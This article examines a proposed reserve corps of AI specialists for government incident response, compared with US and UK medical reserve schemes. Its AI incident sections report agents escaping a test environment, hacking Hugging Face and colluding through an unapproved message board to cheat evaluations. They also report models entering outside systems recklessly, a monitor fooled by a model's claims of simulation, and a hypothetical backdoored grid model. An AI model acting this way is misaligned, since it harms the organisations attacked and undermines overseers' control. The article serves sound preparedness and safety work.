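# Reserve Corps of Technical Specialists for AI Incidents

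## What a reserve corps is and what an AI incident would ask of it

A reserve corps is a standing roster of people with other jobs who have agreed to serve a government when called, and whom the government has at least partly vetted beforehand. Military reserves are the familiar example. A reserve corps for AI incidents would enrol machine-learning researchers and computer-security engineers. They would keep their jobs at companies, universities and laboratories until an activation, the formal decision to call reservists into service, and would then join a government team for a few days or weeks.

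An AI incident here means an event in which an AI system's failure, misuse, theft or unexpected behaviour causes or threatens harm. Examples range from the theft of a model to an AI agent (a system that carries out long tasks on a computer with little supervision) breaking into a company's network. Most incidents would not need a reserve, because the company that runs the system can deal with them. The hard cases arise when a government has to act but has too few people who understand the system at fault. The government then needs surge capacity, which is the ability to bring in skilled people quickly, for a limited time, to supplement its permanent staff.

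*Building AI Surge Capacity* (November 2025) argued that the United States lacks this ability. O'Brien, Williams and colleagues wrote the report for three research organisations: the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), Cambridge ERA and the Institute for Law & AI. They cite *AI Emergency Preparedness* (2024) for their premise that AI-related national security crises are becoming more likely. In that paper, Wasil and colleagues examined how well the federal government could detect and respond to such threats. O'Brien and colleagues asked who would respond, and the most comprehensive of their six recommendations is a national reserve corps, which differs from several similar arrangements.

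Permanent staff work for an agency all year, whether or not there is a crisis. The US Department of Homeland Security hired roughly 50 people for its "AI Corps" in 2024, but despite the name they were permanent staff rather than reservists. O'Brien and colleagues note that a number of them have since left.

A contractor on retainer comes closer to a reservist. Under a "zero-hour" arrangement, an agency signs the contract before a crisis and the experts stay available for rapid call-up. The main difference is that a reservist becomes a temporary government official once the crisis begins, while a contractor still works for the contracting firm, under terms written before anyone knew what the crisis would be.

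Fellows leave their jobs to work full time at an agency for a fixed term, often a year or two, whether or not there is an incident. Those serving when an incident starts are as useful as any other employee, but former fellows have gone back to their careers and have not promised to return.

Volunteers also come forward once the news breaks, and some of them may be the best people in the country for the problem. But nobody has credentialed them, which means checking their identity, qualifications and fitness to practise before deployment. In the middle of an emergency, officials must therefore work out which volunteers are experts, whereas a reserve does this in advance.

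### Why surge instead of hiring

O'Brien and colleagues accept that permanent capacity matters. They give four reasons for building surge capacity as well.

One reason to use a reserve is cost. An agency that kept hundreds of AI security specialists on staff at salaries matching private employers' would spend more than federal budgets allow, and legal limits on federal pay probably rule out such salaries anyway. Another reason is that AI changes so fast that the people with the most current knowledge tend to be those building it. Frontier AI companies, which develop the most capable general-purpose models, employ hundreds of researchers on safety and security. The government's own experts work in small teams with competing duties, at places such as the National Laboratories and the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), which tests AI models for the Commerce Department. A reserve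 is also more flexible, since an agency can call different specialists as threats change, and faster, since permanent recruitment is slow.

Speed is a limited argument for a reserve, because permanent employees can respond at least as quickly. A reserve is faster only than hiring that begins after the crisis has started, and only if it has been prepared in advance. O'Brien and colleagues found that even the government's expedited hiring routes routinely take three to six months. The main arguments for a reserve are cost and the location of expertise, and both depend partly on circumstances that could change. Congress could raise the pay ceilings, for example. O'Brien and colleagues also cite the federal downsizing of 2025 as a reason not to expect permanent hiring soon, but that downsizing reflects one administration's policy.

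One objection to a reserve is that a surge needs competent permanent staff to receive it. They have to recognise the incident, decide which specialists to call, judge whether those specialists are any good, get them into the right systems and act on what they find. Interviews by O'Brien and colleagues support this objection. Agencies need project managers, hiring managers and leaders as well as technical experts, and people who come in for a short time find the non-technical roles difficult. The interviewees also indicated that the government has no comprehensive database of its cleared AI security professionals, so an agency might call up outsiders when the right person already works in another department. O'Brien and colleagues therefore describe an inventory of in-house expertise as the foundational step. The case for a reserve still stands, but a reserve works best as an addition to a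 permanent core and is a poor substitute for one.

### Eight kinds of specialist

O'Brien and colleagues use "AI security talent" to mean people with the technical skill to identify, mitigate and respond to AI risks that threaten national security. In a crisis, these people would find the root cause of a failure, judge what the system or its attacker could do next, contain the damage and repair it. O'Brien and colleagues sort them into eight categories and list the categories needed to respond to each of seven imagined crises. The table describes the categories in plain words and shows how many of the seven lists include each one.

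| Category | What these people do | Crises that require them |
|---|---|---|
| Foundational research and safety engineering | Work out why a model behaves as it does, and develop ways to control and secure it | 6 of 7 |
| Model evaluation and red-teaming | Test a model, attack it on purpose to find its weak points, and examine it after something has gone wrong | 7 of 7 |
| Multi-agent interactions and safety | Study what happens when several models deal with one another, including collusion and runaway feedback | 4 of 7 |
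| Engineering, hardware and monitoring | Adjust a model, watch how much computing power it uses, return it to an earlier version or shut it down | 4 of 7 |
| Adversarial defence | Protect a system under attack, guard its weights (the numbers a model learns in training) and remove hidden sabotage | 4 of 7 |
| Application-layer security | Protect the products around a model from inputs that hijack it or talk it past its safeguards | 0 of 7 |
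| Data integrity and forensics | Trace contaminated or sensitive data and establish where data came from | 4 of 7 |
| Systems safety and risk governance | Check a model's security controls against national and international standards | 1 of 7 |

If the lists are right, a reserve that could recruit only one kind of specialist should recruit evaluators. The zero for application-layer specialists is odd, though, because one of the seven crises begins when a malicious user gets a model past its safeguards to design a pathogen, which is the problem those specialists work on. The authors call the typology a starting point for agencies to revise, and the role of application-layer specialists looks like a place to begin.

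### A compromised AI system on the power grid

One of the two crisis scenarios that O'Brien and colleagues develop at length concerns electricity. Several regional transmission organisations, the non-profit bodies that operate the power grid across large areas of the United States, have jointly deployed an AI model to scan for cyberthreats and defend the grid. The model performed well in testing. Now operators notice small, unexplained fluctuations in power flow, but the model reports no threats. It has also stopped flagging a type of probe against industrial control equipment that it used to catch regularly. A week earlier, a foreign adversary with a record of building cyberweapons invaded a US ally. The operators' security team looks for malware or an intruder and finds neither.

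The operators have two bad choices. If they leave the model running, it may be shielding an attack. If they switch it off, each organisation falls back on its own older tools, and the grid loses its shared defence when it may be under attack. The paper cites the winter storm of 2021, in which damage to the energy grid led to over 200 deaths and tens of billions of dollars in losses, to show how much harm a failure could do. The federal government forms a task force from several agencies and brings in outside AI specialists.

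Diagnosis takes the widest mix of people. Forensic specialists go through the system's logs and rule out simpler explanations, such as an insider. Evaluators check the model's decisions for patterns that suggest manipulation. Others trace the supply chain back through training and installation to find where someone could have tampered with the model. In the end, the team strongly suspects, without proof, that the model contains a backdoor, a hidden behaviour that stays inactive until a particular signal triggers it. In this case, the signal is tied to the invasion.

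Containment takes more than switching the model off, because the power has to stay on. Engineers design override and shutdown procedures that return control to human operators. Other specialists write detection signatures so that operators of other critical infrastructure can check their own systems for the same sabotage. Interpretability researchers, who study a model's internal computations, try to work out what the backdoor does and what triggers it. Their colleagues attack the model with test inputs for the same purpose.

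In the scenario, these repair techniques may not guarantee complete removal of the backdoor, so the specialists also work with the grid operators and the developer to plan a full replacement. The scenario draws on *Sleeper Agents*, in which Hubinger and colleagues trained deceptive models whose hidden behaviour persisted through safety training.

The scenario requires six of the eight categories, all except application-layer security and risk governance. It also requires access and grid expertise that no roster supplies. The specialists need the model's weights, logs and training records, much of which the developer holds, and without access to the model they can do little more than advise. They also need to work beside grid engineers who can tell an abnormal power flow from a normal one.

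O'Brien and colleagues chose the seven crises partly because AI specialists under government coordination could contribute something substantial in each, beyond what the government can already do. The crises therefore illustrate the need for a reserve well, but they cannot establish how often that need will arise. Real events are a better guide to frequency, and several occurred in 2026.

### When AI agents broke into outside systems

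None of the year's incidents looked much like the power grid crisis, and the closest match among the seven crises is the one in which an AI agent built for espionage breaks out of a test environment and spreads. In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that several of its models had broken out of an isolated test environment. The agents then hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. SC Media UK's *1,200 OpenAI agents colluded to cheat evaluations* reports that about 1,200 agents were involved, about 700 of which worked on the attack itself. The agents coordinated through a message board that nobody at OpenAI had approved.

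OpenAI's staff detected and investigated the behaviour, according to OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report*. The company conceded that it could have reacted sooner to prevent the hack, The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported. It then let in three outsiders: two from METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models for dangerous capabilities, and one from Redwood Research, an AI safety laboratory. The three worked on OpenAI's premises for a total of six days, according to their report, *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026). This was about the closest thing to a reserve in action that year, because a few outside specialists with ordinary jobs elsewhere were called in briefly to work on an incident.

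The investigators' difficulties had little to do with skill. OpenAI had planned a two-day visit and invited them back twice when the first data proved too thin. They could not query the internal research model that drove most of the attack, because OpenAI had deactivated and encrypted it, and its own researchers could not use it either. In the LessWrong discussion of *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning*, one commenter objected that the investigators had a fixed list of seven questions, which left out whether the behaviour belonged to a broader pattern. Another argued that nobody should call the work independent while OpenAI could redact the text and decide whether to invite the same people next time. Wijk and colleagues state that, except where they note otherwise, OpenAI redacted nothing that mattered to their conclusions, which answers the worry about redaction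 fairly well but does not address the complaint about the questions.

The second commenter wanted the kind of access that the National Transportation Safety Board, the US agency that investigates transport accidents, has after a crash. A reserve corps would not provide this by itself. Reservists have the legal powers of the agency that calls them, so if that agency cannot compel a company to open its systems, its reservists will also need the company's permission.

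On 30 July, Anthropic disclosed in *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) that its Claude models had entered the systems of three organisations during security tests. In September it added a fourth case in *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents*. In all four cases, the model had been told that it had no internet access, but a configuration error had left the connection open. Meta and Google also confirmed that some of their models had entered real companies' systems during tests.

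Anthropic's own researchers investigated the incidents, and their methods show how much access a diagnosis requires. They read each model's written reasoning. They stopped the record of an incident partway, questioned the model and compared its answers. They reran the model from chosen points with altered evidence to see whether clearer signs of a real target would change its actions. They also examined its internal activations and searched several generations of training data for a cause, but found no definitive one. An outsider could read the reasoning with only copies of the transcripts, but would need the model to question or rerun it, access to its internals to examine the activations, and its training history to search for a cause.

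Anthropic's conclusions also changed. In July it described the incidents as closer to operational failures, because the models' reasoning kept referring to a simulation. By September it had concluded that the models had discounted strong evidence to the contrary and pursued their tasks recklessly, and it said that it should not have relied so heavily on what the models wrote about their own beliefs. *If we had a misalignment warning shot* warns of the opposite mistake, which is to treat a bad action alone as proof of bad intent. It adds that when researchers have looked closely at alarming behaviour, they have mostly found benign explanations. Either error is easy to make in the first week, when a government would be asking for an answer.

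METR's involvement helped uncover an incident before its investigation began. Anthropic's first search, across roughly 141,000 transcripts, missed the fourth incident, which dated from January. Staff found it in August while assembling transcripts to share with METR. Anthropic has since agreed to an independent eight-week METR investigation, which the two can extend. The agreement gives METR access to transcripts from outside the incident period and to employees, who may share confidential information. In October, Abdullahi (2026) reported in *Anthropic Grants AI Safety Evaluator METR Employee-Level System Access* that METR's researchers had also received employee-level access to internal systems for safety reviews. Such access also creates a security risk. METR disclosed two security incidents in 2026, one of them the theft of a key to publicly available models, although it believes the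 attackers reached nothing sensitive.

A fast response mattered less in the January incident than it does in a power grid emergency. The incident went unnoticed for about seven months, and by the time anyone understood it, there was nothing left to contain. The remaining work was slow diagnosis, for which eight weeks of good access is more useful than a team that can arrive within days.

Another case favours permanent staff. According to Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models, reported on 4 August that a Claude model had taken unauthorised actions on the live internet during the institute's own testing. Permanent staff found and reported the problem themselves, so a reserve roster would not have improved that first step.

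### The cryptographic weaknesses of December 2026

On 5 December, Anthropic and OpenAI (2026) said in a joint statement that their researchers had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet while testing unreleased models. The flaws lie in the underlying mathematics and have always existed. The companies said the flaws pose no immediate threat to the public and do not affect the post-quantum standards, which are newer algorithms that the US standards agency chose for their resistance to quantum computers.

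It is debatable whether this counts as an AI incident, since no system failed and nobody misused one. The threat comes from an ability that arrived sooner than officials expected, which fits the definition only if "unexpected behaviour" is read broadly enough to include unexpected skill. A government would still want experts at short notice for this sort of event.

The government already had some of the needed expertise. VandeHei (2026), in *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI*, reported that at least three companies had told CAISI and the National Security Agency (NSA), which makes and breaks codes for the US government, about their progress. He described the NSA as the only federal agency with the skills and staff to test top models by attacking them and to handle an unexpected encryption crisis. The claim that expertise is outside government is therefore half wrong for this kind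 of problem, because the NSA has a vast permanent workforce of its own. But the NSA learned of the weaknesses from the companies, and if VandeHei is right that no other agency has these skills and staff, the others would have to borrow the NSA's people or look outside government.

Outsiders could have helped most by explaining the findings to the public. *The world is not ending* (Caputo, Pantazi and Kay, 2026) sets out the week's events. On Monday, Anthropic announced a theoretical attack on encryption standards for the quantum era, which independent cryptographers judged impractical. On Wednesday, the NSA urged an immediate speed-up of encryption upgrades, citing private disclosures from AI companies. The same day, it joined two other government bodies in denying any immediate and widespread threat. Even cybersecurity experts struggled to tell how serious it was, and cryptocurrency prices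 plunged. A handful of respected university cryptographers, already cleared to see the findings, could have examined them and told the public how worried to be. However, each extra reader would have increased the risk of a leak. The companies had restricted access to the findings, and VandeHei reported a fear among intelligence officials that China could steal the work.

The checking itself takes expert labour. *Some notes about Anthropic's new results* (2026), a cryptography blog post, discusses two earlier findings that Anthropic published in July in *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026). One was an attack on the signature scheme HAWK, and anyone could confirm it by running the code for a few hours and seeing whether it recovered the keys. The other sped up an attack on a reduced version of AES, the most widely used cipher of its kind, and was much harder to confirm.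 A computer-checked proof helps in such cases only if it proves the right theorem, and judging that often takes a human expert.

None of the eight categories covers cryptographers, although O'Brien and colleagues expect AI specialists to work in teams with experts from other fields. The categories also leave out repair, which requires everyone who uses the vulnerable algorithms to replace them. Anthropic and OpenAI now aim to finish replacing them in their own systems in the first half of 2027. A reserve of a few hundred people could not replace them for a whole country.

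### How much of the work AI can do

AI systems already do most of the reading in these investigations. After finding its fourth incident, Anthropic widened the search to roughly 481 million transcripts. A first scan picked out 9.2 million with signs of internet access, and Claude reviewed those, finding the four known incidents again and no others of similar or worse severity. The investigators at OpenAI also relied on AI, using about $400,000 worth at public prices, according to the passages that readers quoted in the discussion of *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning*. OpenAI paid for that, but a government that called up three reservists for a similar job would have to pay for the AI as well as their wages.

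In one error, an analysis agent at OpenAI described another agent's deceptive act without making clear that it was deceptive. A second agent, reviewing the same episode, suggested that the first might have overstated the problem. The investigators saw no evidence that either had lied, but they had mostly used GPT-5.6 Sol, a model that had played a minor part in the attack. Anthropic tested a new monitor that reads models' written reasoning and found that it would have missed the company's most serious incident, because the monitor accepted the model's statements that the target was simulated.

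This shifts a reserve's work towards checking. People still have to choose the questions, compare a sample of the AI's findings with the raw record and notice when a summary is too favourable. Outsiders could also bring different tools. One commenter asked whether METR had been free to use Claude, or models with publicly available weights, instead of OpenAI's own. A reserve with its own access to several companies' models would not need to ask the company under investigation for a model, but it would still need permission or legal power to run any model on that company's records.

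## The Medical Reserve Corps and federal disaster medical teams

After the attacks of 11 September 2001, doctors and nurses volunteered to help, but nobody had an organised way to use them. A hospital must check volunteers' licences before letting them treat patients, and in a disaster it may lack the time or working telephone lines to do so. The United States responded in 2002 with two linked programmes. The Medical Reserve Corps (MRC) recruits volunteers into local units before an emergency, and the Emergency System for Advance Registration of Volunteer Health Professionals (ESAR-VHP) lets states verify volunteers' credentials in advance.

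A separate programme, the National Disaster Medical System (NDMS), enrols clinicians as paid federal employees who work only when the government calls them. It is much smaller than the MRC, whose units are local and unpaid. The Administration for Strategic Preparedness and Response (ASPR), part of the Department of Health and Human Services (HHS), oversees all three programmes.

### Local units and a small federal office

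According to ASPR's *About the Office of Medical Reserve Corps (MRC)*, the MRC has more than 270,000 volunteers in roughly 700 units. Each unit has a sponsor, such as a health department, and a coordinator who runs the unit and matches its volunteers to the community's needs. The federal office provides guidance, training and grants, and keeps in touch through ten regional liaisons, but it does not command the units.

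The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal programmes for Congress, has reviewed the corps twice. GAO's *Public Health Preparedness* (2020) counted 102,767 health volunteers as of September 2019, of whom 43 per cent were nurses and 10 per cent physicians. Another 75,421 volunteers had no medical role and could help with logistics or communications. New York had 12,014 health volunteers, Montana had 17, and Alaska and South Dakota had none.

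The later audit, GAO's *Public Health Preparedness* (2025), draws on interviews with leaders in six states and Puerto Rico. In four of these places the units decided for themselves when to deploy, and in two the state health department directed them. Local control suits floods and vaccination clinics because local officials know what they need, but it also leaves gaps. When wildfires struck Maui in August 2023, the island's unit had no leader, so volunteers filled the role and units on other islands sent people.

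### Checking licences before the emergency

Under ESAR-VHP, each state keeps its own registry. A volunteer submits documents, and the state verifies the person's identity, licence, accreditations and hospital privileges, meaning a hospital's permission for a particular clinician to treat patients there. Once the governor declares an emergency, hospitals can look up the verified record, as *Augmenting the Disaster Healthcare Workforce* explains. The registry sorts volunteers into four levels, according to the credentials they have supplied and the state has confirmed:

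- **Level 1:** clinically active in a hospital, as an employee or through hospital privileges.
- **Level 2:** clinically active in other settings, such as clinics, nursing homes and shelters.
- **Level 3:** meets the basic qualifications to practise in the state.
- **Level 4:** has health care experience or education but may hold no licence, as with students and some retired clinicians. These volunteers can assist with basic care that the law does not reserve for licensed professionals.

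The levels therefore take into account both a licence, which establishes that someone may practise, and current clinical work, which suggests that the person's skills are fresh. A hospital short of intensive-care staff can ask for people at Level 1 and leave the others for simpler duties.

The U.S. Code's *Emergency system for advance registration of volunteer health professional* required HHS to link the state volunteer registries into a single national network by December 2007. GAO reported that in 2020 the registries still could not communicate with one another, but ASPR considered them interoperable because they all used the same data definitions.

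Some unit leaders also told GAO that the application process was cumbersome and that checking applications was a burden in states whose registries had no built-in licence check. The burden was heaviest during the pandemic, when so many people applied that ASPR lent staff to process the forms. A large share of the pandemic's volunteers had not registered beforehand, so advance registration saved no time for them.

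### Licences and liability across state lines

American states license clinicians separately, so a nurse from Ohio cannot simply start work in Florida. The main remedy is the Emergency Management Assistance Compact, which all 50 states have enacted. It lets one state borrow another's personnel, recognises their home licences, and gives them liability protection and cover for injuries at work.

However, the compact covers only a state's own resources, including clinicians the state employs. A state has to extend recognition to private-sector volunteers through legislation, an executive order or some other mechanism. In April 2020, 12 states and the District of Columbia lacked sufficient authority to send volunteers across state lines, according to figures from the emergency managers' association that GAO cited. States can act quickly, though. In March 2020, HHS recommended that they let clinicians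 licensed elsewhere give aid, and by 16 April, 44 had taken some action on licensing for the pandemic.

Liability cover is patchy too. In ASPR's *Medical Reserve Corps COVID-19 Report* (2022), the health department of Seattle and King County, which runs its own reserve corps, lists liability among the matters to consider before using volunteers at vaccination clinics. *What Is the MRC and Why It Matters*, an advocacy article opposing the corps's elimination, describes a long-sought proposal to treat MRC volunteers as federal employees only for legal claims arising from their service and compensation for their own injuries. The federal teams have had this protection for years. The article considers the proposal unlikely to pass while the corps itself is under threat, and gives no count of volunteers who went without cover.

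### What the volunteers did during COVID-19

The pandemic was the largest job in the corps's history. According to ASPR, 80 per cent of units supplied volunteers between March 2020 and March 2022, and the network grew from about 179,000 people to more than 300,000. The National Association of County and City Health Officials (NACCHO), which distributes federal grants to the units, says volunteers contributed over 3.8 million hours, worth more than $132 million. The dollar figure is the hours multiplied by typical wages, so it estimates what the labour would have cost and doesn't measure how much illness it prevented.

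Volunteers staffed call centres, traced contacts, collected specimens at drive-through test sites and gave vaccinations. They spent more than 2 million hours on vaccination clinics alone in 2021. In South Carolina, volunteers drove specimens to the state laboratory at weekends, and physicians sat in on conference calls for regional medical directors who had too much to read. Volunteers who could not leave home repacked cotton balls into bags of 100 for vaccination kits.

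Unit leaders in four of the places GAO studied said that work such as mass vaccination clinics would have been impossible without the corps. They were judging their own programme, and GAO cautions that its interview findings do not generalise to other states. Still, the claim is believable for clinics that needed many people for months.

If the growth figures are right, at least 40 per cent of the people on the 2022 roster joined after the crisis began. Most of the 31 volunteers whom GAO interviewed had joined in 2020 or 2021. During the pandemic, the corps was therefore partly a reserve and partly a way to enrol people who had just decided to help. Such a system is still worth having, since volunteers in 2001 had no equivalent, but it required tasks that newcomers could learn quickly.

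### How many would turn up

None of these figures gives a deployable share, the fraction of people on a roster who can be useful when called. A unit counts towards the 80 per cent no matter how few volunteers it sent. The 3.8 million hours average about 13 for each of the 300,000 people over two years, but they were very unevenly distributed, and one volunteer worked at 70 vaccination clinics. In Virginia, 12,907 volunteers deployed in 2021, and 31 per cent of volunteers served 40 hours or more, according to the Virginia Department of Health's *2021 Program Impact Report* (2023).

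The size of the roster is uncertain. Units must update their volunteer numbers every 90 days, but in July 2024 more than 70 per cent of the counts had no date of last update. Between 2020 and 2023, 41 per cent of units reported the same number every year, although leaders described a surge in volunteers and then a collapse. Of 21 unit leaders who answered a questionnaire, 11 said their listed counts for those years were wrong. GAO judged the data too unreliable to publish national totals from them. This also casts doubt on ASPR's growth figures, which rely on what units report to the agency.

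One unit in Illinois grew from 200 volunteers to about 2,000 during the pandemic and later fell to about 220. Leaders blamed burnout, conflicts with full-time jobs, and a lack of interest in volunteering without another emergency. Some units had also waived required training during the crisis, and reinstating it discouraged volunteers.

The pandemic also took up time that units needed for readiness work. NACCHO's *MRC 2021 ORA Final Evaluation* covers grants of $5,000 and $10,000 for building or strengthening units' ability to respond. Of the units that answered, 63 per cent had been unable to complete their planned activities because of the pandemic, though nearly all of these intended to finish in 2022.

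ASPR has since tightened its checks. Its liaisons now file weekly reports on unresponsive units, and GAO closed both of its recommendations after reviewing progress as of September 2025. ASPR removed or marked for removal 51 units that ignored assessments and other reporting requirements, leaving 692. The King County corps is stricter with individual members, who must keep their contact details current, complete basic training and take part in at least one activity every 12 months. An AI reserve could adopt the same rule at little cost.

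### A small budget that the White House has tried to end

The corps costs the federal government little. ASPR's *FY2026 Operating Plan* (2026) lists $6.24 million for it, or about $24 a volunteer if the roster holds 260,000 people. During the pandemic, Congress added a one-time $100 million, which paid for staff, training and supplies. Leaders in two of the places GAO studied warned that they might not be able to keep the new staff once the money ran out.

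Even the small regular budget is insecure. The president's request for fiscal year 2026 would have eliminated the programme, according to NACCHO, but Congress kept it funded in the full-year health appropriations passed in February 2026. ASPR's *FY 2027 President’s Budget Request Highlights* proposes elimination again. In May, however, ASPR (2026) praised the corps as a lasting national asset and looked to Congress to renew its legal authority. Many units would probably survive the loss of federal grants and liaisons because they have local sponsors. An AI reserve with a single federal sponsor would have no other sponsor to sustain it if federal funding ended.

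### The National Disaster Medical System

NDMS members also have ordinary jobs, mostly in hospitals and other civilian workplaces, but HHS has already hired them as intermittent federal employees. They receive federal pay when they deploy and have the same liability and workforce protections as full-time federal staff. Federal law also protects their civilian jobs while they serve, much as it does for military reservists. These terms settle in advance most of the liability and employment questions that MRC organisers have to work out locally.

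The teams can move quickly. By 27 March 2020, two weeks after the president declared a national emergency, HHS had deployed about 1,200 responders, some to escort possibly infected Americans off cruise ships in Japan and California. That was equal to about a third of the 3,667 people enrolled the previous December. The figure is useful for planning a reserve, but it doesn't show how many people HHS asked to go.

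A separate GAO audit from June 2020, also titled *Public Health Preparedness*, examined whether the roster was large enough. HHS had reached 58 per cent of its target of 6,290 responders.

| Team | What it does | Target | Enrolled, December 2019 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Disaster Medical Assistance | Treats patients and supports local health systems | 4,845 | 2,703 |
| Trauma and Critical Care | Provides surgery, critical care and emergency care | 354 | 212 |
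| Disaster Mortuary | Identifies the dead and supports local mortuaries | 860 | 611 |
| Victim Information | Collects records for identification and liaises with families | 52 | 51 |
| Veterinary | Treats working animals | 179 | 90 |

Each medical assistance team deploys with 35 responders, but its target is 85 positions, to allow for members who are unavailable. A full team can therefore deploy if about two in five of its members are available. If there were still 57 teams, as there were when HHS set the target, they had an average of only 47 members. At the same rate of availability, a team of that size could send about 20 people, little more than half of what it needed.

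HHS had already run short of responders during the 2017 hurricanes and relied on the Department of Defense, among others, for medical staff. GAO found that HHS had no specific strategy for fixing the shortage, beyond advertising its most urgent vacancies first and using a temporary power to hire people without the usual competition.

The auditors doubted the target as well. HHS had multiplied the number of teams by the number of positions on each, but officials could not explain how they had set the number of positions, apart from the allowance for absences. They had not considered a nationwide emergency or several disasters at once, even after the 2017 hurricanes. They also had not considered the needs of groups such as children and the elderly, or that uniformed Public Health Service officers could share the work. The right number might therefore have been higher or lower than 6,290.

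GAO made a similar criticism of the training. HHS required responders to take web courses, including one on protective equipment, but it could not tell whether that course had worked until responders wore the equipment in the field.

### What carries over to AI specialists

The NDMS is a closer model for an AI reserve than the MRC. Much of the MRC's pandemic work could be learned on arrival and done in short shifts, and the King County corps recommends shifts of around six hours with no minimum commitment. Diagnosing a compromised model, however, takes a few specialists working together for days on confidential records, as the outside investigation at OpenAI did. An MRC-style network could still help with simpler work, such as advising hospitals and local governments on which systems to disconnect or update.

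Hiring people before a crisis is the most valuable part of the NDMS design, because federal hiring is slow. The roster also needs to be larger than the team required. If two in five AI specialists were available, a team of ten would need a roster of 25, all with suitable skills.

Specialists may be less available during an AI incident than clinicians are during a medical disaster. Clinicians in a disaster zone are often busy in their own hospitals, so the NDMS can send people from unaffected regions. An AI corps could similarly call on staff from unaffected companies. But when a weakness affects every company at once, as the cryptographic flaws of December 2026 might have done, there are no unaffected companies to draw from. The NDMS target did not account for the equivalent case in medicine, a nationwide emergency.

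The MRC's "mission sets", which GAO describes as standard statements of what a unit can do, are a useful planning tool. A mission set for medical surge specifies the types of volunteer, whether they need licences and what training they must have. An AI version might specify who and what a team needs to examine a model for a backdoor. Unlike a list of names and job titles, it would help an agency know what to request.

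The biggest gap is that AI specialists have no equivalent of a medical licence. A medical licence means that someone outside the hospital has examined the holder, that the holder may legally do certain kinds of work, and that a regulator can withdraw the permission. A clerk can confirm all this from the licence number without knowing any medicine. By contrast, no American state licenses machine-learning researchers, and computer security certificates are not legally required to work in that field. No AI specialist could therefore show the basic qualification to practise that defines Level 3 on the ESAR-VHP scale.

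AI work requires no state licence, so a specialist from California faces no licensing barrier to working in Texas. But a reserve would have to find its own evidence of competence. The nearest substitute is probably the other half of the medical scale, current work at an institution that trusts the person. A hospital judges a clinician for its own purposes before granting privileges, and an AI company makes a similar judgement when it lets an engineer work on its most capable models. However, relying on employers would favour company staff over independent researchers, and an employer's trust is harder to check than a licence number.

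A practical test would be fairer to outsiders. Examiners could plant a hidden fault in a model and ask candidates to find it, which is similar to the work the power grid scenario requires. Such a test would become outdated much faster than a medical examination, because the models and the methods for studying them change within months. The government would need permanent staff who know the field well enough to keep rewriting the test and mark the answers.

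## The recall of retired clinicians during COVID-19

In March 2020 the United Kingdom tried to expand its health service within weeks by bringing back doctors and nurses who had left it. The people it wrote to had qualifications that a regulator could look up, and thousands of them wanted to help. They were not a reserve corps, because they had not promised to serve or been trained for a recall. The regulators filled their temporary registers within days or weeks, but few of the people on them reached a hospital ward that spring.

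### Getting back on the register

A clinician cannot practise in Britain without registration, so the recall began with the professional regulators. The Medical Act 1983 already let the General Medical Council (GMC) register suitable people as doctors once the health secretary advised it of an emergency. In *Witness Statement of Mr Charles Hamilton Massey*, Massey (2024), who heads the council, told the public inquiry into the pandemic how it used this power. In March 2020, after talks with the UK's four chief medical officers, the council wrote to about 15,000 doctors who had left the register in the previous three years, so that they could decline before the recall began. The health secretary activated the power on 25 March, and by 3 April the council had registered 34,837 doctors. Some had left the register as long ago as March 2014, and others were still on it but had given up their licence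 to practise. The council excluded anyone under investigation or sanction.

The council registered these doctors automatically and let them opt out, so the total is a better measure of how many were eligible than of how many were willing. In January 2021 it instead invited 2,533 recent leavers to volunteer. It registered 774 more doctors over the next three months, so the acceptance rate was at most about 30 per cent.

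Nurses and midwives had to wait for the Coronavirus Act 2020, which allowed the Nursing and Midwifery Council (NMC) to open a temporary register on 27 March, and they had to apply to join it. The NMC first invited people who had left within the past three years. It later invited those who had left four or five years before, but restricted their practice. It also admitted overseas nurses who had only their final clinical examination left to pass. It did not invite people over 70, but they could apply. According to NHS England's *7-Point Plan Nursing Review Group* (2020), an official review of the nursing effort, about 73,000 people were eligible and 14,251 joined.

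The Coronavirus Act also suspended rules that could have cut the pensions of retired health workers who returned to work. This removed one reason to refuse, but it is hard to tell how many people it persuaded because the appeals to return went out at about the same time.

### From the register to a job

Registration gave returning clinicians permission to work, but they still needed jobs. In England, a national scheme called Bringing Back Staff helped place them. Returners filled in a survey about their skills and availability, and the outsourcing company Capita soon took over the survey. The scheme ran employment checks centrally and passed returners' details to regional teams. These teams offered the returners to trusts, the public bodies that run hospitals, which could then give them contracts.

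The table shows how many people reached each step. The nursing figures come from the review and run to July 2020. The doctors' figures, from June, come from a notice by the Royal College of Surgeons of Edinburgh, *Bringing Returning Doctors into the Workforce, GMC Survey Results* (2020). The figures for all professions come from NHS England's *Focus on recruitment*, published that summer.

| Group | Came forward | Passed checks | Details sent to employers | Employed |
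|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nurses and midwives in England | 11,834 joined the register | 3,490 | 3,490 | 1,007 |
| Doctors | About 16,000 answered the survey | About 6,000 | Not stated | Under 10% had an offer |
| All professions | Not stated | 15,245 | 8,755, to acute services | 2,140 |

The biggest loss among nurses came before any of these steps, because almost 59,000 eligible people never joined the register. Of those who did join in England, the scheme lost 8,344 (about 71 per cent) during checking and matching, before it could offer them to an employer. It lost another 2,483 (about 71 per cent of the remainder) at the hospital stage, before they started work. These losses include some nurses who did work, because the count of starters leaves out those whom the scheme sent to NHS 111, the telephone advice line, and those who gave up on the survey and rang their local hospital.

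Officials had little information about this at the time. On 21 April, England's chief nursing officer asked colleagues how many returning nurses had worked their first shift. Binyon (2020), an NHS England official, replied the next morning that the scheme tracked people only until a trust or other body received their details. By then, 8,950 nurses and midwives had gone to the regions and 2,785 had been "deployed". Binyon also reported that 15 to 20 per cent of those who joined the register withdrew before deployment. Some were isolating or did not want front-line work, while others failed the checks or stopped answering messages.

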